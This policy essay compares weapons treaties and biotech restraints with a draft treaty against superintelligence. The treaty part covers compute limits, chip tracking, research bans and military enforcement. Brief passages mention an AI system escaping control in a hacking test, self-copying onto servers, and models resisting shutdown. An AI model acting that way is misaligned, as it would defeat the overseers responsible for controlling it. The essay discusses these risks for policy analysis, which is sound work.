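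The penalties have mostly been diplomatic and financial. Western governments expelled Russian diplomats after Salisbury, and the European Union has frozen the assets of people and companies it links to chemical weapons. Russia also failed to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council for the third time in a row, while Ukraine won one, according to *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. If the British account is right, none of this appears to have changed Russian behaviour much. Members could refer the matter to the Security Council, but Russia has a veto there.

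### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention uses the same kind of criterion. Under Article I, members may never develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may keep enough anthrax to test a vaccine, but a tonne would be very hard to justify. The treaty has no counterpart to the OPCW, only a support unit of a few people in Geneva. Members are supposed to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but many don't.

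The Soviet Union broke the treaty on an enormous scale. Soon after signing it in 1972, the government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian network of drug and vaccine institutes. Some staff made medicines, but others developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

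An earlier warning came in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Other treaty members could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, but they had no right to inspect the laboratory. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

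Biological weapons would be harder to inspect for than chemical weapons. With enough nutrients, a millionth of a gram of bacteria that double every hour can grow to about a kilogram in 30 hours. A cheater can therefore destroy a stockpile before a visit, keep one vial and start again afterwards, so counting stockpiles is a weak check. AI model weights pose a similar problem, since one hidden copy is enough to restore a system that inspectors thought was gone.

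Members began negotiating a protocol on verification in 1995. The draft would have required governments to declare relevant facilities and accept random visits, and it would have created an organisation to investigate suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would still fail to catch cheats and that visits could expose company secrets and defensive research. American drug companies had strongly resisted routine visits, unlike the chemical companies a decade earlier. Because the talks required consensus, they collapsed after the American rejection.

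The Biopreparat case supports both sides of that dispute. Its civilian work would have given any visitor an innocent explanation for most of the equipment. But when American and British experts toured four of its sites in January 1991, they saw enough to conclude that the programme was meant for war, though they knew from Pasechnik what to look for. Supporters of the protocol claimed only that visits would force a cheater to spend more on its cover and take more risks, not that they would catch every violation.

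A new attempt to strengthen the treaty was close to a decision in late 2026. Members set up a working group in 2022. By the end of its August 2026 session, diplomats had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had five working days left, from 7 to 11 December. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

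Agreement may be further off than the percentage makes it look. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that governments are not bound by the paragraphs they have accepted until they agree on the whole text. The group works by consensus, and Iran and Russia raised objections at recent sessions. The United States also questioned wording about legally binding verification. Even if the group agrees on the whole text, its report would recommend one body to review scientific developments and another to promote cooperation, and would settle which aspects of verification members should discuss next, but it would not create an inspectorate.

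CBW Events points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared in the 1970s, and gives the treaty much of the credit. That is plausible, but governments may also have avoided these weapons because they are unpredictable and can infect the army that uses them. The treaty could do little about a government that wanted them anyway, as Biopreparat shows.

### When the purpose is in dispute

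Governments sometimes misuse the permitted purposes. The chemical treaty lets police use tear gas but forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare, and in a national report published in November 2026, Ukraine accused Russian troops of doing so. The exception for law enforcement has also caused problems domestically. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an opioid gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Members did not declare that spraying such drugs is inconsistent with law enforcement until 2021, when they voted to do so over Russia's opposition.

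Defensive research is even harder to judge, because scientists who want to protect people from a weapon may need to make some of it. In 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to find out how well it spread bacteria. American officials said the work was defensive. Critics replied that the biological treaty bans delivery devices designed for hostile use and makes no exception for studying them. If a rival had secretly done the same, American officials might well have called it a violation.

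The criterion can also cover far more than its drafters meant. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, put irritant chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of a woman who had an affair with her husband, and the woman burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, since she had used a toxic chemical for a purpose that was clearly not peaceful. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned her conviction because it doubted that Congress had meant to make an ordinary local assault a chemical weapons crime.

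### A general-purpose criterion for AI

A legislature could copy the treaty's wording and forbid advanced AI systems except where developers intend them for permitted purposes and their abilities, autonomy and computing power are consistent with those purposes. Suppose a company trains a system to plan hospital operations, and tests show that it can also break into servers and copy itself onto them. Those abilities do not fit the stated purpose, just as 500 tonnes of chlorine do not fit an army base with no waterworks. The company would have to remove or explain them. The law would not have to define superintelligence, and a company could not escape it by inventing a new design.

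Comparing a model's abilities with its purpose is much less informative for general-purpose models. If a company sells one model to write software, teach chemistry and draft contracts, almost any ability is consistent with such a broad purpose. An inspector can tell chlorine in a water tank from chlorine in a shell by where it is, but an AI model's abilities to repair software and to attack it come from the same weights, and a user can switch between them with a single instruction.

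A small change can turn an AI system that designs medicines into one that designs chemical weapons. Researchers at an American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, had a system that designed possible medicines and penalised any that looked toxic. In 2021 they changed it to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and many new ones that it predicted to be at least as deadly. An inspector visiting a week earlier would have found only a company looking for medicines. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, and doing so would still have required ingredients, equipment and skill.

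Another difficulty is that the criterion depends on what people intend, while an AI system can escape control without anyone intending it. The criterion would probably have allowed the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, because skill at hacking is consistent with the purpose of testing hacking. It would also allow most of the decisions that add up to gradual disempowerment, since each has a peaceful purpose. It would work better against a company that openly set out to build a system beyond human control.

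The rules for Schedule 1 chemicals offer a stricter model. A country may make or keep sarin and similar agents only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may never hold more than a tonne of them in total. An AI law could treat some abilities the same way, letting only a few supervised laboratories build systems that have them, to learn how to detect and stop them. Resisting shutdown is a good candidate for such a rule because customers have almost no use for it. The rule would suit hacking poorly because security companies need it every day, much as industry needs thiodiglycol. A limit on quantity would also do little for AI, because people can copy software.

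Legislators could also follow the treaty in separating the lists used for inspections from the definition of the crime. A compute threshold could determine which companies must file declarations and admit inspectors, while a general criterion determined what was illegal. If the threshold became outdated, inspectors would miss some companies, but a dangerous system below it would still be illegal. The American superintelligence bill instead uses its list of traits to define what is forbidden, which gives companies clearer warning. Clear warning matters more in a criminal statute than in a treaty. Governments can argue for years over whether a stockpile has a peaceful purpose, but an engineer who faces 20 years in prison needs to know whether the work is legal before starting it.

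## Human cloning and heritable genome editing

Governments banned poison gas and germ weapons only after armies had used them. Biologists have sometimes stopped earlier, giving up or postponing work that some of them wanted to do. They paused certain genetic experiments in 1974, and almost all of them have refused to clone people or to make babies with edited genes. Since December 2024, many have also asked that nobody create mirror-image bacteria, which, like superintelligence, do not exist yet.

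### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that a biologist who heard about the plan feared the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene and urged Berg to stop. Mertz gave up the experiment.

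By 1973 other researchers could join DNA from different species, making what is called recombinant DNA, and copy it in bacteria. In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking their colleagues to pause two types of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first as producing self-copying DNA with genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the second as joining DNA from animal viruses to self-copying DNA. Other work could continue. The letter had no legal force, but researchers appear to have respected it.

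The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work should resume with safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each with precautions. These ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at work to using airlocks, showers and bacteria that could hardly grow outside the laboratory. A few experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, were to wait for better precautions.

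The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this scheme in 1976. An institution that broke them could lose its grants, but companies that took no federal money had no such reason to comply. Officials relaxed the rules over the following years as the experiments proved less dangerous than people had feared. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for a short pause followed by supervision, but not for a permanent ban.

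Commercial pressure began before the pause ended. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi reports that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, then broke the new safety rules while racing to clone the gene for insulin. Their own small profession had written those rules only a few years before.

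### How the United Nations lost a cloning treaty

The birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that scientists could clone an adult mammal. They put the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed, and the egg developed into an embryo. Reproductive cloning and research cloning both start with this procedure and differ only in what happens to the embryo. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place it in a woman's womb. In research cloning, scientists destroy it after a few days to obtain stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue.

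In 2001 France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against reproductive cloning. Hardly any government wanted to defend cloning babies, but governments disagreed about whether to ban research cloning too. The United States, Costa Rica and many others wanted the treaty to ban both. They objected to creating embryos in order to destroy them, and argued that once laboratories were full of cloned embryos, nobody could reliably stop a doctor from implanting one. Britain, Belgium and others hoped research cloning would lead to new treatments and wanted each country to decide for itself whether to allow it.

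A treaty that covered only reproductive cloning would have given both camps something they wanted. The stricter camp refused it because banning only one kind of cloning might imply that the other was acceptable. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter, and a year later governments gave up on a treaty and turned to a non-binding declaration.

The UN General Assembly's Legal Committee approved the Declaration on Human Cloning on 18 February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). Times Higher Education's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents* (2005) reported opponents' argument that such a divided vote left the text without political weight. The full Assembly adopted it on 8 March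 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so only 44 per cent of the 191 members voted for it. The Washington Times (2005) reported that another 36 members were absent and that the United States had worked for the text behind the scenes.

In the declaration, the United Nations asks states to ban all human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", which would condemn all cloning, or "to the extent that", which would let a government decide that research cloning is compatible with human dignity. Britain voted against the declaration and continued to license research cloning.

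Supporters of a superintelligence ban could repeat this mistake if they reject any law that doesn't also restrict other advanced AI. Casar's "skinny bill" on self-improvement avoids the mistake by restricting less.

### National cloning laws

Without a global treaty, the rules depended on where a scientist worked. A 1998 Council of Europe protocol bans cloning human beings, but it binds only the countries that ratified it. In 2004, France made reproductive cloning punishable by up to 30 years in prison and also banned research cloning. The US House of Representatives passed bills against all human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate did not, largely because of the same dispute over research cloning. The United States still has no federal law that expressly bans human cloning, though some states do.

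Britain's 1990 fertility law defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", but cloning creates an embryo without fertilisation. In November 2001 a judge accepted a campaign group's argument that the law therefore did not cover cloning. Within three weeks Parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman any embryo created "otherwise than by fertilisation". Higher courts later overruled the judge.

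The drafters of the 1990 law described the only method they knew. The drafters of the 2001 law instead banned every method except the accepted one, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention bans every purpose except the permitted ones. Legislators who define dangerous AI by today's training methods could repeat the 1990 mistake. The 2001 solution would be hard to copy because there is no single accepted way to build AI.

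Nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person, and the laws are only part of the reason. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. They had implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies. Few doctors would risk that many failed pregnancies, and patients rarely want a clone. Research cloning also lost much of its appeal after 2006, when Japanese scientists found a way to turn ordinary body cells into something very like embryonic stem cells.

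### He Jiankui and the edited babies

Genome editing is more tempting than cloning, because it might prevent inherited disease. CRISPR, a tool developed in 2012, made it cheap to cut DNA at a chosen place. If scientists edit an embryo, the resulting person can pass the change and any mistakes on to their children.

In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to use edited embryos for pregnancies until the safety problems were solved and there was broad agreement in society. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* sets similar conditions, and neither statement specifies who decides whether they have been met. Chinese health ministry rules had forbidden such pregnancies since 2003, but they carried no criminal penalty of their own.

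He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, edited embryos to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls, and a third child was born later. KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China* reports that he used forged ethics approvals to recruit couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. Clinics already had safe ways to help such couples have uninfected children, so the medical benefit was slight.

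The rules relied on hospitals and ethics boards to notice violations, but forged documents could deceive them. Some foreign scientists knew of He Jiankui's plan and objected privately, but did not alert the authorities. The public learned of the work only after the twins' birth, when a journalist found the trial in a Chinese register and He promoted it himself. A scientist who did not want fame might have kept the work secret for much longer.

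On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019). The court convicted him and two colleagues of illegal medical practice. The Scientist's *China Sentences Gene-Editing Scientist to Three Years in Jail* quotes the court's finding that the three men lacked the certification to practise medicine. A licensed doctor who did the same thing might therefore have been harder to convict.

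Since March 2021, China's criminal code has forbidden implanting edited or cloned human embryos, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. The new crime is easy to define because it depends on a physical act, the transfer of an embryo to a womb, which happens months before a birth. AI development has no such obvious moment. A training run is also a physical event, but both harmless and dangerous models may require one.

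### Companies that want to edit embryos

No other edited babies are known to have been born, but some investors now want to develop the technology. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting of around 100 people in Berkeley in June 2025, where some attendees hoped to edit embryos for intelligence and strength as well as health. That year, three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were reportedly considering pregnancies with edited embryos.

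Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started Origin Genomics in New York. The company tests editing tools on cells from donated embryos and says it is doing only research for now. Tie argues that if editing proves safe, it would be unethical not to pursue it. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a couple who invested in the company and donated embryos. The woman has an inherited condition that leads to bowel cancer. Screening the couple's embryos for the mutation identified one healthy embryo, but the resulting pregnancy ended in a miscarriage.

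American law bars such companies from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though private laboratories can still do research. Since 2015 Congress has used its annual spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve medical trials, from considering applications that involve edited embryos. The ban is simple and effective because officials don't need to judge how dangerous a particular edit is. But Congress could end it without a vote on embryo editing, by leaving the clause out of a spending bill.

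The obvious way around a national ban is to work abroad. Preventive has raised $30 million from backers including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and considered working in the United Arab Emirates, according to Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian report that relays other media. Preventive's founder says it has no current plans to implant embryos. Alta Charo, a bioethics scholar, told NPR that she feared "genome-editing tourism". Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist in London, worried that companies would rush, make a mistake and set back work that might eventually help patients. His objection could persuade people in the field who reject moral arguments against editing.

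### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise molecules partly by shape, so they might fail to detect it, and most antibiotics and natural predators might not harm it. If it escaped, it could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants.

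In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists published a warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. According to ZME Science, they concluded that mirror bacteria "should not be created", even with built-in safeguards. They thought such bacteria were at least ten years away. Kate Adamala, one of the lead authors, had held an American government grant to work towards mirror cells, so she was giving up her own project.

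The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, written by scientists who helped host a conference in Singapore in September 2026, reports that there is no binding international ban on mirror life, though UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to set red lines.

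The most concrete step so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026. It forbids federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" certain dangerous results, including mirror organisms. That wording covers deliberate work, accidents and recklessness. An independent body must review any research that might fall under the ban before it receives funding. Scientists who unexpectedly reach a forbidden result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, and those who fail to report it can lose federal funding for up to five years.

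An AI law could use the same sequence of review, stopping and reporting for models that turn out to have a forbidden skill. But the policy is enforced through grants, so it only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow the rules. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require a new statute. The policy also generally permits purely computational work, so a scientist could still design a mirror bacterium on a computer.

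Researchers disagree about how early to stop work that could lead to mirror life. Mirror-image molecules are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients, is built almost entirely from right-handed amino acids, according to The Straits Times. A ban on all mirror chemistry would block such drugs, but a ban on only the finished organism might come too late. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that the first successful experiment could make containment impossible. They reject the usual approach of adjusting rules as evidence arrives because there may be few reliable warnings. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence make much the same argument.

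*AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, a May 2026 column in Mint, claims that the scientists' call halted progress and that the moratorium has held. That is weak evidence so far that the moratorium works, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in that time anyway. Kalra and colleagues also warn that somebody might still try because they don't believe in the danger, trust their own safeguards or hope to make a weapon. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly objects that stopping points agreed among researchers do little against a person who wants to cause harm.

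### Why scientists held back, and whether AI companies would

The most important reason for restraint is probably that it meant giving up little. Armies don't need cloned soldiers, who would take 18 years to grow up, and embryo screening already helps many couples avoid inherited disease. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that nuclear weapons gave countries a strategic advantage, whereas mirror bacteria appear to offer no substantial benefit. By contrast, scientists accepted only a brief pause on recombinant DNA research, which promised new medicines and large profits.

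Frontier AI does not meet this condition. Companies sell their most capable models, and governments want them for intelligence and defence. If specialised tools could replace general systems, as Harari argues, some of the benefit might survive a ban, but that possibility is unlikely to persuade companies to stop.

The moral aversion that helped to ban human cloning is partly present for AI. Most people find the idea of cloning a child repugnant, and religious groups helped to turn that feeling into law. The campaign against superintelligence has also attracted religious leaders, and in the Future of Life Institute's poll 64 per cent of Americans wanted its development to wait for proof of safety. But a cloned baby is easy to picture, whereas a forbidden AI system might look like a better version of a product people already use. Aversion can also weaken with experience. Many people once objected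 to IVF, which is now routine.

Biologists also depend on people who can refuse them. A university scientist needs grants, a journal to publish in and an ethics board's approval, and a fertility doctor needs a licence. He Jiankui forged his ethics approval, but he still lost his career and went to prison. The leading AI companies pay for their own research, can publish on their own websites and need no general licence to train a model. They do depend on investors, cloud providers and chip makers, but most of them earn more when the companies build larger systems.

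Mint's column lists five conditions that made the mirror-life pause possible: agreement that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money, a small community, no state that had staked its position on winning, and pioneers willing to abandon their work. It argues that AI meets none of them. That is fair for money and state rivalry, but too strong for the other three. Only a few companies can train frontier models, so in that sense the group that would have to agree is smaller than the one that respected the 1974 pause. Hinton and Bengio, two of the field's pioneers, support a prohibition, and several company heads say they would accept a slower pace. None of this has produced a lasting halt, because the pioneers do not run the companies and no company wants to stop alone.

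Legislators could supply some of what is missing. The American bill would make companies dependent on a government licence, and a treaty could restrict research as well as products. But neither would make advanced AI less valuable. An AI company that obeyed a ban on its best models might have to give up most of its expected growth, whereas a fertility clinic loses little by obeying a cloning ban because almost nobody requests cloning. AI regulators would therefore face far more lobbying and evasion than fertility regulators do.

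## A draft treaty against superintelligence

Governments would have to give up far more under a worldwide ban on superintelligence than they do under a ban on cloning. In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft that would stop companies and states from training new frontier models, possibly for decades. Its fifteen articles come with notes on why they chose each rule and which older treaties they borrowed from. The researchers offer the text as an example, call its numbers guesses and accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

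The drafters argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the agreement. Their own estimate seems higher, since MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand could reasonably find the draft much too burdensome.

### Banning the steps as well as the goal

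Article I bars members from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence (ASI), or trying to, and requires them to stop everyone in their territory from doing so. They must also prevent activities that "materially advance toward ASI", because nobody knows how much more progress would produce it. The drafters cite the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent but wanted a stronger ban, partly because they fear a company could build superintelligence by accident.

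The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This would be as hard to prove as the American bill's similar test, the power to destroy or disempower humanity, but the draft doesn't require anyone to prove it. Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to create superintelligence, so an inspector would only have to count training operations.

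This avoids most arguments about what superintelligence means, but even a huge weather model trained without permission would count as an attempt to build superintelligence. The drafters say they would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system could do, but no one can reliably predict that before training.

### The training limits

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
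| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited without a special exemption |
| More than 10^23 in further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited without a special exemption |

The draft treaty's ceiling on training compute is a tenth of the threshold in the American bill. It would have outlawed the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 x 10^24 operations. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the ceiling. The drafters set it low partly to allow for better training methods. They compare it to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits forced the great powers to scrap warships they already had.

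Companies could keep running their existing models. They could also retrain them within the lower limit, which should be enough to correct many faults. The American bill's pause would not allow such retraining.

Suppose a hospital group in Lyon wants to train a model on its patients' scans, using 3 x 10^22 operations. Under the draft treaty, it would first have to report its code, its data and the compute it expected to use. An American and a Chinese inspector at the training site would then both have to approve the run in writing. They could examine the scans but not take copies away. The hospital could use only training techniques on an approved list, and officials could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The treaty's technical body could spare the hospital much of this by exempting medical models or presuming approval for them.

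The drafters' decision to leave existing models in use now looks less sound. They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. Fifteen months later, METR attributed most of the acceleration it found at Anthropic to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. The drafters had foreseen this problem and warned that once a model can automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how they train it, which would require more invasive monitoring.

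### Moving the chips to declared sites

Limits on training would achieve little if people could train large models in secret. Each member would therefore have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a declared site, where inspectors could check how the chips were being used. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Large data centres could mostly stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site, but would still own them and could use them remotely.

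The drafters chose the number 16 to fit the training limits. On their assumptions, 16 chips need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone secretly using 100 chips would reach the 10^24 ceiling in about four months. The drafters admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

Members would update their lists of clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction. Factories that make AI chips would have to accept monitoring or stop making them. Countries outside the agreement normally could not buy the chips or the machines that produce them. Access to chips is meant to persuade countries to join.

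Taiwan produces most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China does not accept it as a state. The drafters suggest copying an existing nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Forbidding research

Article VIII would restrict four kinds of research:

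- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- ways to train AI across many scattered sites, or to evade the compute limits
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

Officials would classify each restricted project as controlled or prohibited, and would monitor the controlled ones. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

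The drafters call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that compute limits cannot work without them, because developers keep learning to do more with less compute. Progress can also come in jumps. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find an entirely different approach that needs very little compute.

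Critics can reasonably call this censorship. The drafters' main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Since American courts have treated source code as speech, a ban on publishing and teaching algorithms would be hard to defend.

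The wording would also cause trouble, because researchers would have to decide whether a new method "significantly" increased capabilities towards superintelligence, much as the American bill would make them guess what "greatly accelerate" means. A clearer but broader version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two members of the institute. It would restrict any improvement in the methods behind frontier models that made them more capable or efficient, as well as all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

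American and Chinese officials could enforce the research limits by interviewing scientists, monitoring where they work and placing auditors inside former AI companies. The book's version would also track researchers' whereabouts. The drafters estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, so following many of them might be feasible. They also suggest paying people to do other work, as Western governments did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

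The drafters' best reply to objections about surveillance is that letting research continue could lead to more intrusive monitoring. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips and eventually people's home computers, which the drafters consider wrong even if it were possible. This is a good argument if the research ban works. But the drafters concede that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach unnoticed, so governments might end up watching both the scientists and the computers.

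### Medicine and other benefits

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up some useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It would allow specialised work on diagnosis, drug discovery, new materials and self-driving cars, and officials could permit such projects to exceed the training ceiling. The agreement would probably allow a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but probably not a general system that could read the medical literature, propose a treatment and plan the trial. Nobody knows how many treatments patients would lose without such general systems.

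The limits on chip research could also affect people who have no interest in AI. The drafters want to stop the development of more efficient chips partly because such chips would make data centres easier to hide. They expect the limits to do negligible damage outside AI, but acknowledge that some of the processes used to make AI chips are also used for phone chips. Unless officials defined the banned research carefully, the ban could slow improvements in phones and laptops, and it would leave data centres using more electricity than they otherwise would.

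### Government by two countries

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. They would fund the technical body, appoint its head and decide everything by consensus. In an emergency, the head could immediately change the compute limits and the boundaries of forbidden research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

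The drafters argue that this reflects who leads in AI and allows quick decisions. It would also give everyone else very little say. Amendments would take effect once the council agreed on them, so France could be bound by rules it had opposed. It could leave the treaty only by giving up its large chip clusters.

The consensus rule would also let the United States and China block inspections of their own sites, because a challenge inspection would need the council's unanimous approval. Each would have to rely on its own spies to check on the other. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused government cannot refuse a challenge inspection. The book's version is closer to that model, since a majority of a 15-member council could order an inspection. That would be fairer to smaller countries, but the United States and China would be less likely to accept it.

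A body that controls chips and research could abuse its power. The drafters reply that the present course is more dangerous, because as few as one to ten people might control an obedient superintelligence, whereas a ban would give societies time to build better institutions. They also suggest narrow legal powers and transparency. The argument about relative danger answers people who expect superintelligence soon, but it is less convincing to anyone who doubts that, since the ban would create powerful officials at once. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, discuss slowing AI down more generally, but they are unsure whether the benefits would outweigh the costs. They recommend against setting up any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

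### Six stages

The drafters do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. They describe one hypothetical path:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and announce large training runs in advance.
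3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect and other countries join.
5. Governments use the time to work on making superintelligence safe and on problems such as unemployment and misuse.
6. They build superintelligence under supervision.

Under the sixth stage, the prohibition is conditional rather than permanent, even though the agreement has no end date. The first two stages would be useful even if the others never happened, because advance notice of a training run could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

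Each year spent on the early stages would make the fourth harder to enforce, because chips will spread, training will need less compute, and governments may build secret data centres. The drafters emphasise this danger of delay elsewhere. MIRI hopes that a crisis or near miss could suddenly create the political will. The Hugging Face breach was arguably a near miss, but it has not had that effect.

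### Leaving the agreement

A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has similar wording but requires only three months' notice. During the year, the departing country would have to destroy its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or send them somewhere the council approved.

The rule is meant to prevent a withdrawal like North Korea's. It might work on a small country that imports all its chips. But the United States seems very unlikely to let China decide where to send the contents of American data centres, and the agreement would probably collapse if either country left. The drafters mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or moving important data centres to third countries. These might keep both countries in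 the agreement, but they would require each government to trust its rival with a large part of its economy.

### Sanctions, sabotage and air strikes

Article XII would let any member act against a country or group if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence or was about to start. Except in an emergency, members would first have to try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres.

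Under the draft, these attacks would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. The attacker could not use an attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review each attack afterwards.

These limits are weaker than they look. Under the presumption in Article II, a training run smaller than DeepSeek-V3's could count as an attempt to build superintelligence, and a single member could decide that the evidence was good enough. If the council's findings also require consensus, as they seem to, the council could not condemn an American or Chinese attack unless the attacker agreed.

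The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments claim a right to act before an imminent attack, but training a model is not an attack in any ordinary sense. Members could perhaps agree to tolerate strikes on one another, but their agreement would not bind a country that never signed. If that country had nuclear weapons, bombing its data centres could start a nuclear war.

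Scher and colleagues reply that states would use force against such a threat whatever a treaty said, so it is better for the treaty to specify when they may do so and when they must stop. They also argue that a credible threat of force would deter countries from trying. Abecassis, one of the drafters, presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

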